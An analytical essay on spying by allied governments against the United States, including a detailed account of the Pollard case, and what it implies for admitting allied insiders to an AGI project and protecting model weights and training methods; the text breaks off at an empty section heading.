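# Espionage by friendly governments against the United States, and what it implies for AGI secrets

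## How friendly governments spy, and why the question arises for AGI

In friendly espionage, a government secretly collects information from an ally or partner. The issue arises for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, because some proposals would have allied countries help build or oversee an American AGI project. People from those countries might pass the project's secrets home. Friendly governments have long spied on the United States. In the 1980s Israel used Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, as a spy. In the 1990s South Korea's naval attaché in Washington received documents from Robert Kim, a Navy computer specialist. France recruited employees of American technology companies.

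Strictly speaking, an ally has a defence treaty with the United States, as France and South Korea do, while a partner cooperates closely without a treaty. By this definition Israel is a partner, though almost everyone calls it an ally.

Pollard and Kim were both American citizens and insiders, meaning they had authorised access to the secrets they passed on. The naval attaché was a foreign government's officer and saw only what Kim gave him. An AGI project with allied members would also have allied insiders, meaning nationals or officials of an allied country whom the United States itself has given access. Pollard's case is good evidence of what Israel wanted and what it would risk to get it, but much weaker evidence of how an Israeli engineer would behave inside an American laboratory.

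### What counts as spying

*The Legality of International Espionage* takes its definition of espionage from the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which defines it as obtaining information, or trying to, clandestinely or under false pretences. Much of what allied officials do in Washington falls outside that definition. According to The Cipher Brief, allied governments have offices in the Pentagon and officers in the intelligence units of American military commands. The United States invites this kind of liaison. Diplomacy is also lawful, and every embassy employs political, economic and military specialists to find out whatever it legally can about the host country.

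In *Spying Among Friends*, an article for the Baltimore Sun, Lewthwaite (1985) wrote that spying begins when a government finds, pays and controls someone who hands over secret documents. That person is the agent, and the intelligence officer who directs the agent is the handler. Some agents are volunteers, who offer secrets before anyone approaches them. A helpful official whom nobody pays or directs is not an agent, and one academic told Lewthwaite that the trade calls such a person a "close contact".

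Lobbying aims to change policy and need not involve secrets, but it can overlap with espionage. DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026) reports that Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, passed confidential information about Iran policy to Israel through the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. A court convicted Franklin; Israel and AIPAC deny the account. A leak to the press also differs from espionage, because it gives the secret to every government at once and may happen without a foreign handler asking for it.

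### Four routes

The best-known way friendly governments spy on the United States is through an American agent. In 1954 the Dutch embassy in Washington admitted receiving secrets from Joseph Petersen, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. Lewthwaite reports that the embassy said it had thought Petersen had permission to share them. Petersen was sentenced to seven years in prison. After such a case, the U.S. government usually orders a damage assessment, an official study of what the spy took and what harm followed.

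An intelligence officer under embassy cover works in the host country with a diplomat's title. In its 2024 indictment of the Korea analyst Sue Mi Terry, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a South Korean intelligence officer had posed as a diplomat at South Korea's United Nations mission in New York; Terry's lawyer called the allegations unfounded (Fortune, 2024). Such officers often handle agents, so the two routes overlap. The host country can expel the officer but normally cannot put the officer on trial, because of diplomatic immunity, which the agent does not have.

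A third way for friendly governments to spy is through companies. *Spying on Friends and Foes* (Dictus, 2022) describes how Ronald Hoffman, a manager at an American defence contractor, sold software developed under a classified Air Force contract to four Japanese companies, including Nissan and Mitsubishi. The software identified rockets from their exhaust trails. Dictus treats the sale as an example of spying by an ally, but names only companies as the buyers. Stealing commercial or technical secrets is called economic espionage when it is done by or for a government, and industrial espionage when a company does it for itself. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened, and some governments may prefer that ambiguity. *Economic Espionage* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described one friendly country that had no foreign intelligence service and used its private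 companies to collect economic intelligence from the United States.

A government can intercept communications without anyone on the inside. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reportedly monitored email addresses at the White House between 1998 and 2006, using a list of about 4,000 search terms that also covered the State Department, the Treasury and parts of the armed forces, according to DW's *German intelligence 'spied on White House'* (2017). Later research by a journalist at the newspaper Die Zeit, summarised in heise online's *Eavesdropping among friends is okay*, suggests that the BND knew roughly a dozen of Air Force One's radio frequencies and repeatedly listened to Barack Obama's telephone calls from the aircraft, helped by faulty encryption. Keeping allied nationals out of an AGI project would not prevent this kind of interception.

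### Why friends spy

Elbridge Colby, a former US intelligence official, argued in *Why We Must Spy on Our Allies* that an alliance is a defence pact based on self-interest, and that its members still pursue their own policies, sometimes in secret, on matters where an ally may lose money or lives. The National Interest published the article after the 2013 disclosure that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

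Taiwan shows how a particular difference with Washington gives a friendly government a motive to spy. A 1979 American law requires Washington to help the island arm itself for its defence, and Washington has sold it billions of dollars' worth of weapons. But Washington also wanted better relations with Beijing. *When Allies Steal Secrets*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 2004 after the arrest of a former State Department official suspected of passing documents to Taiwanese intelligence, argued that Taipei might spy to learn how far it could move towards independence before it lost American support, and at what point help would come in a crisis. No ally would readily answer those questions, and a reassuring answer would be hard to believe.

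Checking what a friend says is therefore a separate motive for spying, and it extends to intelligence the two countries already share. Heritage Foundation's *The case for spying on friends* notes that a hostile country may steal a secret from the friend who received it, and that finding the leak may require spying on that friend. An onward leak occurs when the ally that obtained a secret sells or trades it to a third country, or loses it to one through a spy in its own ranks.

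Friendly governments also spy to get technology, which costs less to steal than to develop. GAO did not name the countries it described. One spied on the United States to build up its own defence industry and to obtain information that it could sell or trade to others. Another wanted to become self-sufficient in arms. The selling and trading matter for AGI because a friendly government that steals a secret may pass it on.

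### The United States does it too

The United States spies on its allies. Lewthwaite writes that it reportedly monitored British coded messages during the Suez crisis of 1956. The Los Angeles Times article cites a former senior intelligence official on a case from the 1980s, when German companies were supplying Libya with technology usable for weapons of mass destruction. The German government would not share all its intelligence, so the United States acted on its own to get the rest. The evidence that the United States monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's communications is stronger, because it comes from NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. A White House spokeswoman told The Intercept (2014) that the government was "not monitoring and will not monitor" the chancellor's communications, but did not deny having done so before. She added that the United States gathers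 foreign intelligence "of the type gathered by all nations".

Allies are also a regular subject of American intelligence reporting. Dictus coded the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, for 1961 to 1973. About a quarter of the 48,099 country mentions concerned NATO members or other states with formal ties to the United States. Reporting on NATO members was more often about politics and economics, while reporting on communist countries was more often military. The count cannot show how much of this reporting came from spying, because the brief also draws on embassies and newspapers.

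Former directors of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have described spying on allies as a matter of judgment. Richard Helms told Lewthwaite that allies usually do not spy on each other, but that now and then "a little bit of spying" might be the only way to learn something important. William Colby thought anyone who spied on Canada would be out of their mind, because they could just ask the Canadians.

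Europeans have been no more consistent. Merkel responded to the NSA's monitoring by saying that spying on friends is never acceptable, but it soon emerged that Germany's BND had been spying on allied governments for decades. DW's *Germany spied on Kerry* (2014) cites German media reports that the BND had picked up calls by two American secretaries of state, Hillary Clinton and John Kerry. It also says that Washington had learned of the Clinton interception from a BND employee who was allegedly spying for the United States.

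Officials therefore often shrug off a new case. When France told five Americans to leave in 1995, its prime minister, Édouard Balladur, said that such events "occur regularly on both sides of the Atlantic". The Los Angeles Times' *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Briber* observed at the time that friendly governments usually send the spies home and put nothing on the record.

*Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) uses a formal model to give a reason why friendly states keep quiet about each other's spying. Two states each have a leader and an intelligence officer. In every round, each officer chooses how hard to spy, from 0 to 1, and that number is also the probability that the other state's leader finds out. A leader who finds out can expose the spying, which ends the game, or ignore it and keep the benefits of good relations for another round. If those benefits are large enough, leaders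 tolerate spying up to an unspoken threshold and officers stay below it. Friendly states should therefore be less likely than enemies to expose the spying they discover.

The model leaves out a middle course that governments often take, which is to prosecute the agent and carry on with the alliance. American law makes that easy. *Gorin v. United States* (1941) concerned a Soviet agent who had paid a civilian investigator at a naval intelligence office in California for the contents of more than fifty reports, most of them about Japanese activities in the United States. The defendants argued that the reports were innocuous. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove intent to injure the United States. Intent to benefit a foreign nation is enough, and the statute makes no distinction "between friend or enemy". The justices added that a foreign government's status may change.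 By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on the same side, and a few years later they were adversaries.

Prosecution also lets a government show its own employees that selling secrets to an ally leads to prison, which a diplomatic protest cannot do. A government can want this even when it forgives the ally, whose cooperation it needs.

Public reports of spying by friendly governments are harder to interpret. In June 2026 NBC News reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had raised its rating of the Israeli spying threat to "critical", the highest level. According to Dawn's *Pentagon raised threat of Israeli spying on US to highest level* (2026), the story rested on two US officials and one former official, and one of the three had seen the internal message. Both governments denied the story, but they would probably do that whether it was false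 or they were protecting their relationship. The German intelligence specialist Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told DW that Washington had let the report out to put pressure on Israel during the war with Iran.

### How governments limit what a friend can take

Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spying, begins with deciding who may see what. A clearance is a government's finding that a person is fit to see secrets up to a given level. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the American background check can take months or years and covers criminal and financial records, sometimes with interviews of friends and family and a polygraph test. Foreign officials on exchange usually arrive with a clearance from their own government, which the United States accepts under a security agreement. Much of the vetting of an allied insider could therefore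 fall to the government that might later want the secrets.

A clearance alone does not give access to every file. Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, each open only to named people who need it, so that an insider who turns spy can give away only one part of a programme. Some documents also carry markings that bar release to any foreign government. Amble, an editor at the national security website War on the Rocks, attributes both these restrictions and spying on allies to the limits of trust between friendly governments.

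Under a further rule, a government that receives a secret from another may not pass it on without the consent of the originator, the agency or government that supplied it. Britain, for example, should not give an American report to a third country unless Washington agrees. The rule lets governments share more than they otherwise would. But it is a promise between services, so it offers no protection if the recipient breaks it or has a spy in its ranks.

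### Two kinds of AGI secret

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. AI Frontiers notes that the files may be terabytes in size, but someone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. Because the weights are stored in known places, a developer can guard the building, limit how fast data leaves, and require two people to approve sensitive actions. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories would not require direct read access to the full weights of the most advanced model, so the strictest limits could apply to small groups.

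Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models. A researcher can memorize one, so guards and download limits can't stop it from leaving. Compartmentalizing the work helps, but it keeps colleagues from sharing what they learn. Methods and weights are also exposed to different people. An allied scientist hired to improve the models would learn methods by doing the job, whereas an allied official on an oversight board might need neither methods nor weights.

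Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now hold both kinds of secret. They develop the models, keep the weights and decide whom to hire. The government's rules on clearances, compartments and originator consent protect its own secrets and do not normally cover a company's training methods. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of the people who hold such secrets already live and work in an allied country.

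## Four views on trusting allied insiders

Hardly anyone has written about allied spying and AGI together. People who design AGI projects worry mostly about theft by China, and people who write about spying between allies usually have diplomatic and military secrets in mind. Together, their arguments still support four views. Washington could keep allied nationals and officials out of an American AGI project, let them in, decide country by country and secret by secret, or disregard nationality and guard against all insiders equally.

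### The proposals at stake

The most detailed plan for including allies is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that set up a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the AI.

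Each country's voting power would match its ownership share. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would hold 15% together. Countries that agreed not to train advanced models of their own would receive another 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy shares, but without votes. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not approve them alone.

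Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that would have half of its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. The newsletter edition suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of pieces restores it and fewer reveal nothing. With nine founders and a two-thirds threshold, six would have to agree before anyone could read the weights.

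These precautions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Forethought also wants very strong information security, but against states outside the project. It concedes that "more actors" could make security harder than in a project run by the United States alone, but doesn't discuss what a founder might steal. Splitting the weights would help a little, because no ally would have a usable copy in storage. But computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and encryption doesn't protect algorithmic secrets that a researcher remembers.

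Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries as founders because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four because they have power over the supply of advanced chips. It leaves Taiwan, the home of the leading chipmaker TSMC, out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Forethought doesn't consider a country's record of spying, so South Korea qualifies through its chip industry despite its naval attaché's spying in the 1990s. France and Israel could each buy a share later, but Forethought doesn't explain why they aren't founders.

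The newsletter edition adds that the author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, for reasons unrelated to spying. AI may improve less explosively than the author once expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make companies ensure their models behave as intended.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would give allies less power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes a partnership between the US government, leading companies and allies that include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Israel is not on the list. Washington would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, who could withdraw if they objected strongly enough. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would handle security for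 the buildings, networks and staff.

The location of the project's data centres affects how easily an allied government could spy on it. Forethought's plan would put some of them in allied countries, presumably with local people working there, whereas under Belfield's plan an ally would need a person inside an American facility or a way into an American network.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, second to a purely national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's judgments, not measurements, but they show that even a supporter of allied membership expects it to reduce security.

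The main alternative is a project under the US government alone. A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a programme might work, with a board that could veto key decisions and a division to plan for emergencies such as the theft of model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should build it.

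### Keep allies out

Friendly governments have spied on the United States when they thought it worthwhile, and they don't regard this as a hostile act. This makes allied insiders hard to screen. Background checks are designed to find debts, grudges and hidden contact with an enemy, and a loyal official of a friendly country may have none of these. Such an official could copy a file for their own government without feeling disloyal.

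The loss would also be permanent, because the United States could not recall a copied model. The government that took it could keep using it, improve it, or trade it to someone else. After an ordinary spy case, by contrast, the United States can change a code or move a source out of danger, and much of what the spy took goes out of date.

The closest to a named advocate of this view is the consultancy Gladstone AI. Its founders interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), a study of how the US government might run a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. The study says the technology must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America". It focuses mostly on China, but a footnote adds that other powers have probably penetrated the American laboratories too. Researchers interviewed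 for the study generally believed that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If so, an allied scientist could pass one on in conversation, without smuggling anything out.

Yet Harris and Harris would include foreign researchers, because many of the best AI researchers come from abroad. They would have the government vet and hire them, possibly through a much larger version of the Limited Access Authorization, which lets people without US citizenship see certain classified information. A project can employ foreign scientists and remain under American control. The full case for exclusion, that allied nationals should stay out because allied governments spy, is pieced together from separate arguments.

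Official practice came close to this view for a time in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption at the G7 summit in France. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relays a New York Post report in which an American official called the idea of exempting another country "completely illogical".

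The ban lasted less than three weeks. Cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift it, warning that the ban could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to restore access. In September the White House asked for an American review before Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could examine new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies".

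According to Anthropic, the officials behind the June order were concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that could help users find weaknesses in software. The order was not about allied spying, and it covered the use of finished models, not access to their weights or to the methods behind them. Still, it shows that the US government is prepared to treat its closest allies like any other foreigners when a model seems dangerous enough. Members of Congress have been more selective. The Washington Times (2026) reports that senators wrote a letter about foreign nationals in the laboratories of the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, and that they were worried about Chinese nationals.

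Supporters of exclusion can also borrow an argument from Forethought, which warns against assuming that governments will behave as they do today if they come to believe that AGI is close. They may fear "total disempowerment" by whoever builds it first. Forethought uses this point to explain why allies would press to join, but the same fear could persuade a government to steal, including one that had never before thought an American secret worth risking a scandal for.

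### Let allies in

On this view, the known spying by friendly governments was limited. They used a few agents to learn about particular subjects, and the alliances survived when the agents were caught. An AGI project also needs things that only allies can provide. Forethought and Belfield make this last argument at length but say little about spying by allies, so the argument that the spying was limited comes from people who write about intelligence.

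Chips are the clearest example. As Belfield points out, American companies design the most advanced AI chips and run many of the data centres that use them, but foreign companies dominate the stages in between. ASML in the Netherlands makes essential manufacturing equipment, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korean and Japanese firms supply other parts of the chain. According to Forethought, if Washington went ahead alone, such countries might threaten to withhold chips or equipment, sell to China instead, or forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. They could also build a rival, as European countries did when they set up Airbus to compete with Boeing.

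Belfield doubts that a rival would get far, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. But even a failed attempt would divert chips and researchers from the American project. Washington may have to decide how much it would give up to avoid that.

The project would also need foreign talent. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. This is a good argument against excluding foreigners in general, but a weaker one for admitting allied governments. Many of these researchers come from China and India, and an American laboratory can hire a Canadian without giving Canada a vote. The workers' motivation may matter more. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024),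 an essay written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argues that enough of the workers will have to believe that their mission makes many countries safer, not just one.

Legitimacy is the hardest benefit to measure. Belfield argues that people in other countries would have more reason to accept decisions about AGI if several democracies shared in making them. Rivals might also be less afraid of a surprise attack, because an American president would find it hard to involve a group of allies in such a plan and keep it secret. This assumes the allies know what the project is doing, which would also give them more information they could pass on.

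Belfield accepts that allies could raise the risk of espionage "by adversaries", but replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with NATO and even more with the Five Eyes. These allies have satisfied Washington that they can protect it. This reply addresses onward leaks to countries such as China and Russia, but not the possibility that an ally protects the secrets well and keeps a copy for itself.

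A better answer from supporters of membership is that an ally with a share of the profits and a say in how the project uses its models has less reason to steal them than a country that is shut out altogether. How much less would depend on the terms. Under Forethought's proposal, the eight smaller founders would own less than 2% each on average, and under Belfield's, allies would have no formal vote. A government in that position might still want its own copy of the models in case Washington stopped consulting it.

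### Decide by country and by secret

A third view is that "allies" is too broad a category. Some friendly governments have recruited American officials, some are known mainly for spying on companies, and others have little or no public record of spying on the United States. On this view, it would be odd to give Britain and Israel the same access, or to refuse both, just because both are friends.

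The United States already makes distinctions of this kind. Just Security notes that export rules let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but contain no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Belfield describes three tiers of foreign partners in the programme to develop the F-35 fighter. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how soon it would get the aircraft.

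Zelikow and colleagues come closest to applying this approach to AI. They propose a coalition to study the most dangerous uses of AI and prepare defences, but take no position on how governments should build AGI. They would begin with the cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes and expand from there. They write that extending it to the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", because that alliance grew out of the particular needs of signals intelligence in the Second World War.

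Zelikow and colleagues would put chip-producing countries in a separate and larger suppliers' group, whereas Forethought makes power over chips a qualification for founding membership. The difference matters because a country can be indispensable as a supplier and still be a bad place to keep secrets. Zelikow and colleagues also name Israel among the countries that dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China. That might be grounds for inviting Israel under Forethought's reasoning, but it would not be enough under Zelikow and colleagues' proposal.

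Allied insiders can also be given access to some secrets and not others. An engineer at an allied chip company could learn what the hardware must do without learning how the project trains its models, and an official on an oversight board could work with only safety tests and deployment plans. Research staff's access is harder to limit.

The weak point is that Washington would base its choices on a record of only the cases that became public. A government with a clean record may have behaved well, or it may have spied without being caught, or the United States may have dealt with its spying quietly. Politics would affect the choices too, because changes of government and strategy in Washington can matter as much as anything an ally has done. Zelikow and colleagues recall the arguments over sharing nuclear secrets with allies between 1942 and 1963. Close cooperation with Britain broke down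 and later resumed, and the most important disputes after that concerned France and West Germany. The Eisenhower administration moved towards more sharing, and the Kennedy administration retreated from it.

### Nationality is the wrong test

Jonathan Pollard, Robert Kim and Joseph Petersen were all Americans. A ban on allied nationals would have stopped none of them, and it might have made matters worse if it had led security officers to watch everyone else less closely. Belfield points out that several of the Soviet spies in the wartime atomic project were also American, although people who worry about foreign scientists remember Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. Harris and Harris warn that Beijing pressures some US citizens of Chinese origin through relatives and property in China.

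The Just Security article offers the most practical version of this view. It recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Vetting would depend on how much harm a person could do. Most foreign employees would need only immigration status and watch-list checks. Those who worked with unreleased models or tested them for dangerous abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo the strictest checks, including continuous monitoring. Companies would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate sensitive information that no stored file contains.

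Under arms export rules, which provide a precedent, nationality alone does not bar a person from seeing technical data. In some cases an employer can rely on a security clearance from the government of the country where it operates, or can check whether the person has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with their agents. The article proposes that contacts and conduct should decide most cases.

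However, it is about foreign employees, especially Chinese ones, so applying the same checks to Americans extends its argument. Doing so could be awkward in California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters. State law lets people request a copy of some background reports that an employer commissions, and a company can't safely show a suspected spy its counterintelligence file. Just Security suggests that the federal government do the sensitive part itself and give the companies only a recommendation. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting.

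Vetting by contacts also works less well for allied insiders than for other foreigners. A British official on secondment talks to the British government every week as part of the job. If screeners count these contacts as a danger, they are in effect screening by nationality again, but if they ignore the contacts, they will miss the route by which an allied government would receive the secrets.

The fact that the best-known agents were Americans also proves little, because nearly everyone with access to American secrets is American. If 95% of insiders were citizens and the rest were allied nationals who were five times as likely to spy, citizens would still make up almost four-fifths of the spies. Comparing the two groups fairly requires knowing how many allied nationals had access and how many of them abused it, which the Pollard and Kim cases don't show.

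Another difference would remain even with better vetting. An American who passes secrets to an ally usually stays within reach of an American court, but an allied scientist goes home when the contract ends, taking along whatever they learned, and may never have to do anything that looks like spying.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much control over AGI one country should have, and can't be settled by studying spy cases. Much of the rest depends on questions that can be at least partly answered from the historical record.

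1. Do friendly governments spy because Washington withholds something they need? If Israel used Pollard mainly to get intelligence that the United States had refused to share, admitting allies might remove the motive. If Israel wanted more than any ally would ever share, it would not.

2. Who makes the first move, and could screening have caught the agent? A government that recruits insiders calls for different defences from one that accepts what a volunteer brings. Robert Kim's case bears on both, and on how much Washington can expect from the vetting that Just Security recommends.

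3. Do allied governments steal technology from private companies, as well as diplomatic and military secrets? Companies hold most of the secrets that matter for AGI, which makes the French operations of the 1980s and 1990s more relevant than their modest fame suggests.

4. What have allied scientists done when the United States let them in? Pollard and Kim were not allied insiders. The British and other foreign scientists in the wartime atomic project were, and some of their governments wanted a bomb of their own.

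5. How common is spying by allies, and how much of it goes unseen? Anyone who wants to sort countries by their record needs to know how complete the record is.

6. Have some friendly governments refused secrets that a volunteer offered them, and what has it cost the others to be caught? Restraint by even a few countries would support admitting some allies and not others. Light penalties would suggest that fear of discovery does little to hold the rest back.

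7. Do lessons from paper files and military hardware apply to model weights and training methods? A government that would not risk its alliance for a stack of naval reports might risk it for AGI. On the other hand, the owner of a stolen model still needs an enormous number of chips to get much use out of it, and not every ally has them.

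## Israel and Jonathan Pollard: did withheld intelligence cause the spying?

Jonathan Pollard told American investigators that he spied for Israel because the United States was withholding intelligence that Israel needed. Israel's reasons for using him may have been different. The fullest account is the CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment that draws on long interviews with Pollard after his arrest. Investigators tested his answers with a polygraph and compared them with records of the documents he had signed for. Even so, Pollard is the only source for most of what the Israelis told him, and the CIA warned that he had a history of exaggerating. An appeals panel released much of the text in 2012, but most of the chapters on damage are still blacked out.

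### How the operation ran

Pollard joined naval intelligence as a civilian analyst in 1979. By his own account, he decided to spy in the autumn of 1983, after the bombing of the US Marine headquarters in Beirut. He thought the American response was weak, and reasoned that a government unwilling to protect its own interests in Lebanon might not help Israel in an emergency. The CIA believes he had been considering espionage since at least 1980 or 1981. In the spring of 1984, he and Anne Henderson, whom he later married, asked a friend to act as a go-between with the Israelis, but the friend refused.

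In late June an old friend of the Pollard family, a pro-Israel activist, telephoned Pollard to say that a senior Israeli air force officer wanted to meet him. The officer was Colonel Aviem Sella, a celebrated fighter pilot on study leave in New York. Pollard offered his services as soon as they met, in a bar at the Washington Hilton, so he was close to a volunteer, although he did not make the first contact. The CIA thought Israeli intelligence had probably already learned of his grievances through the family friend, who had been discussing Israel with him since 1981.

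As a sample, Sella asked for documents on Saudi Arabia and Soviet air defences, and for photographs of the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel had bombed in 1981. He assigned a Hebrew letter to each of several pay telephones near Pollard's home, so that he could ring Pollard, mention a letter and then call the matching one. Pollard brought a briefcase full of documents to their second meeting, and the Israelis copied them at the third, in the Maryland home of the Israeli embassy's science attaché.

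In November 1984 Pollard flew to Paris to meet the people running the operation. He had assumed he was working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but he was working for LAKAM, a smaller bureau that collected scientific intelligence. Richelson (2012), in *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case*, notes that an earlier CIA survey of Israel's intelligence services did not mention LAKAM. LAKAM's head, Rafi Eitan, was a veteran intelligence officer who had advised the Israeli prime minister on terrorism. Joseph Yagur, the science counsellor at Israel's consulate in New York, replaced Sella as Pollard's handler. Eitan warned Pollard that Israel faced a "technological Pearl Harbor" and held a ceremony to swear him in as an Israeli citizen. He also told Pollard to resign from the Navy if anyone there asked him to take a polygraph test.

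The Israelis agreed to pay Pollard $1,500 a month, roughly his take-home pay from the Navy. According to the CIA, they raised this to $2,500 in February 1985. They also gave him at least $10,000 in cash in Paris, a diamond and sapphire ring for Henderson, and about $12,000 for a trip to Israel and Europe the following summer. His lawyers later put the total cash at about $25,000. The CIA's figures add up to well over $40,000, so the lawyers may have left out the lump sums.

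Eitan promised to put another $30,000 a year for ten years into a Swiss account under the name Danny Cohen. The CIA says the FBI arrested Pollard before anyone deposited money, but prosecutors told the court that the Israelis had made deposits.

The large deliveries began in January 1985. Pollard spent four or five hours one evening carrying five suitcases' worth of papers from his office to his car. He told the security guard that he was moving them to another building, and the guard let him prop the door open. The next day he took them to the Washington apartment of Irit Erb, a secretary at the Israeli embassy. From then on he delivered papers every second Friday and, after the Israelis had copied them, collected those he had to return. On the last Saturday of each month he met Yagur to discuss what to bring next. The Israelis later took a second apartment in the building and put only copying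 equipment in it.

In the autumn of 1985 Pollard's official job was to follow terrorism and drug trafficking in North America and the eastern Caribbean, but his commanding officer noticed how much Middle East material he was handling. On 25 October a colleague reported seeing him leave the building with classified papers. Agents from the FBI and the Naval Investigative Service stopped him outside it on 18 November. Over the next three days he warned Yagur by telephone and lied to the investigators, which gave Yagur, Sella and Erb time to leave the country. On 21 November Pollard and his wife drove to the Israeli embassy to ask for asylum. A security officer turned them away, and the FBI arrested them outside.

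### What Israel asked for

Pollard handed over more than 800 classified publications in 17 months. The CIA estimates that he also supplied about 1,500 messages containing daily intelligence summaries. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, gave a looser figure of more than 1,000 messages and cables in his statement to the court about the harm Pollard had done, *Jonathan Pollard Sentencing Affidavit* (Weinberger, 1987). He added that the documents would have filled a space six feet by six feet by ten feet.

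Yagur set the priorities in Paris. Arab and Pakistani nuclear programmes came first, followed by chemical, biological and other unusual weapons in Arab hands. The third priority was Soviet aircraft, missiles and air defences, which Israel expected to face in Arab armies, and the fourth was the size, position and readiness of Arab forces. Yagur later asked more specifically about Syrian drones, a missile that Egypt was developing with Argentina, and the health of the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad. He also gave Pollard an emergency telephone number and a code word to use if war seemed imminent.

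In Paris, the Israelis asked for only one document by name, the RASIN manual, an NSA guide to radio signals. Israel had gained access to the communications of Soviet military advisers in Damascus and wanted to know whether it could decrypt them. When Yagur repeated the request in January 1985, he already had the manual's first chapter and showed it to Pollard. The public version of the assessment does not explain how Yagur got it.

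According to the CIA, the Israelis "never expressed interest in US military activities, plans, capabilities, or equipment". They did not ask for American codes either. Sella had told Pollard at their first meeting that Israel would not seek information on American military capabilities, and Pollard's lawyers say he set the same limit himself.

Eitan also asked for material containing "dirt" on Israeli politicians, the names of Israelis who were informing for the United States, and details of American intelligence operations against Israel. Yagur, standing behind Eitan, shook his head violently, and afterwards told Pollard that obtaining such things would end the operation at once. *Defendant Jonathan J. Pollard's Second Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* also describes Pollard refusing Eitan because he suspected that Eitan wanted the material for political blackmail. The two accounts can both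 be true, and they suggest that Yagur and Eitan disagreed about how far Israel could safely go.

Israel also showed less restraint towards the United States than it first appears. Yagur asked about an American government committee that coordinated arms sales to the Middle East, and whether Pollard could join it, which would have given Israel a source on American policy. After his arrest, Pollard spoke of moving to the State Department's intelligence bureau, where he could have influenced policy and still stolen documents. It is unclear whether he ever discussed this with the Israelis.

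### What Washington shared and what it refused

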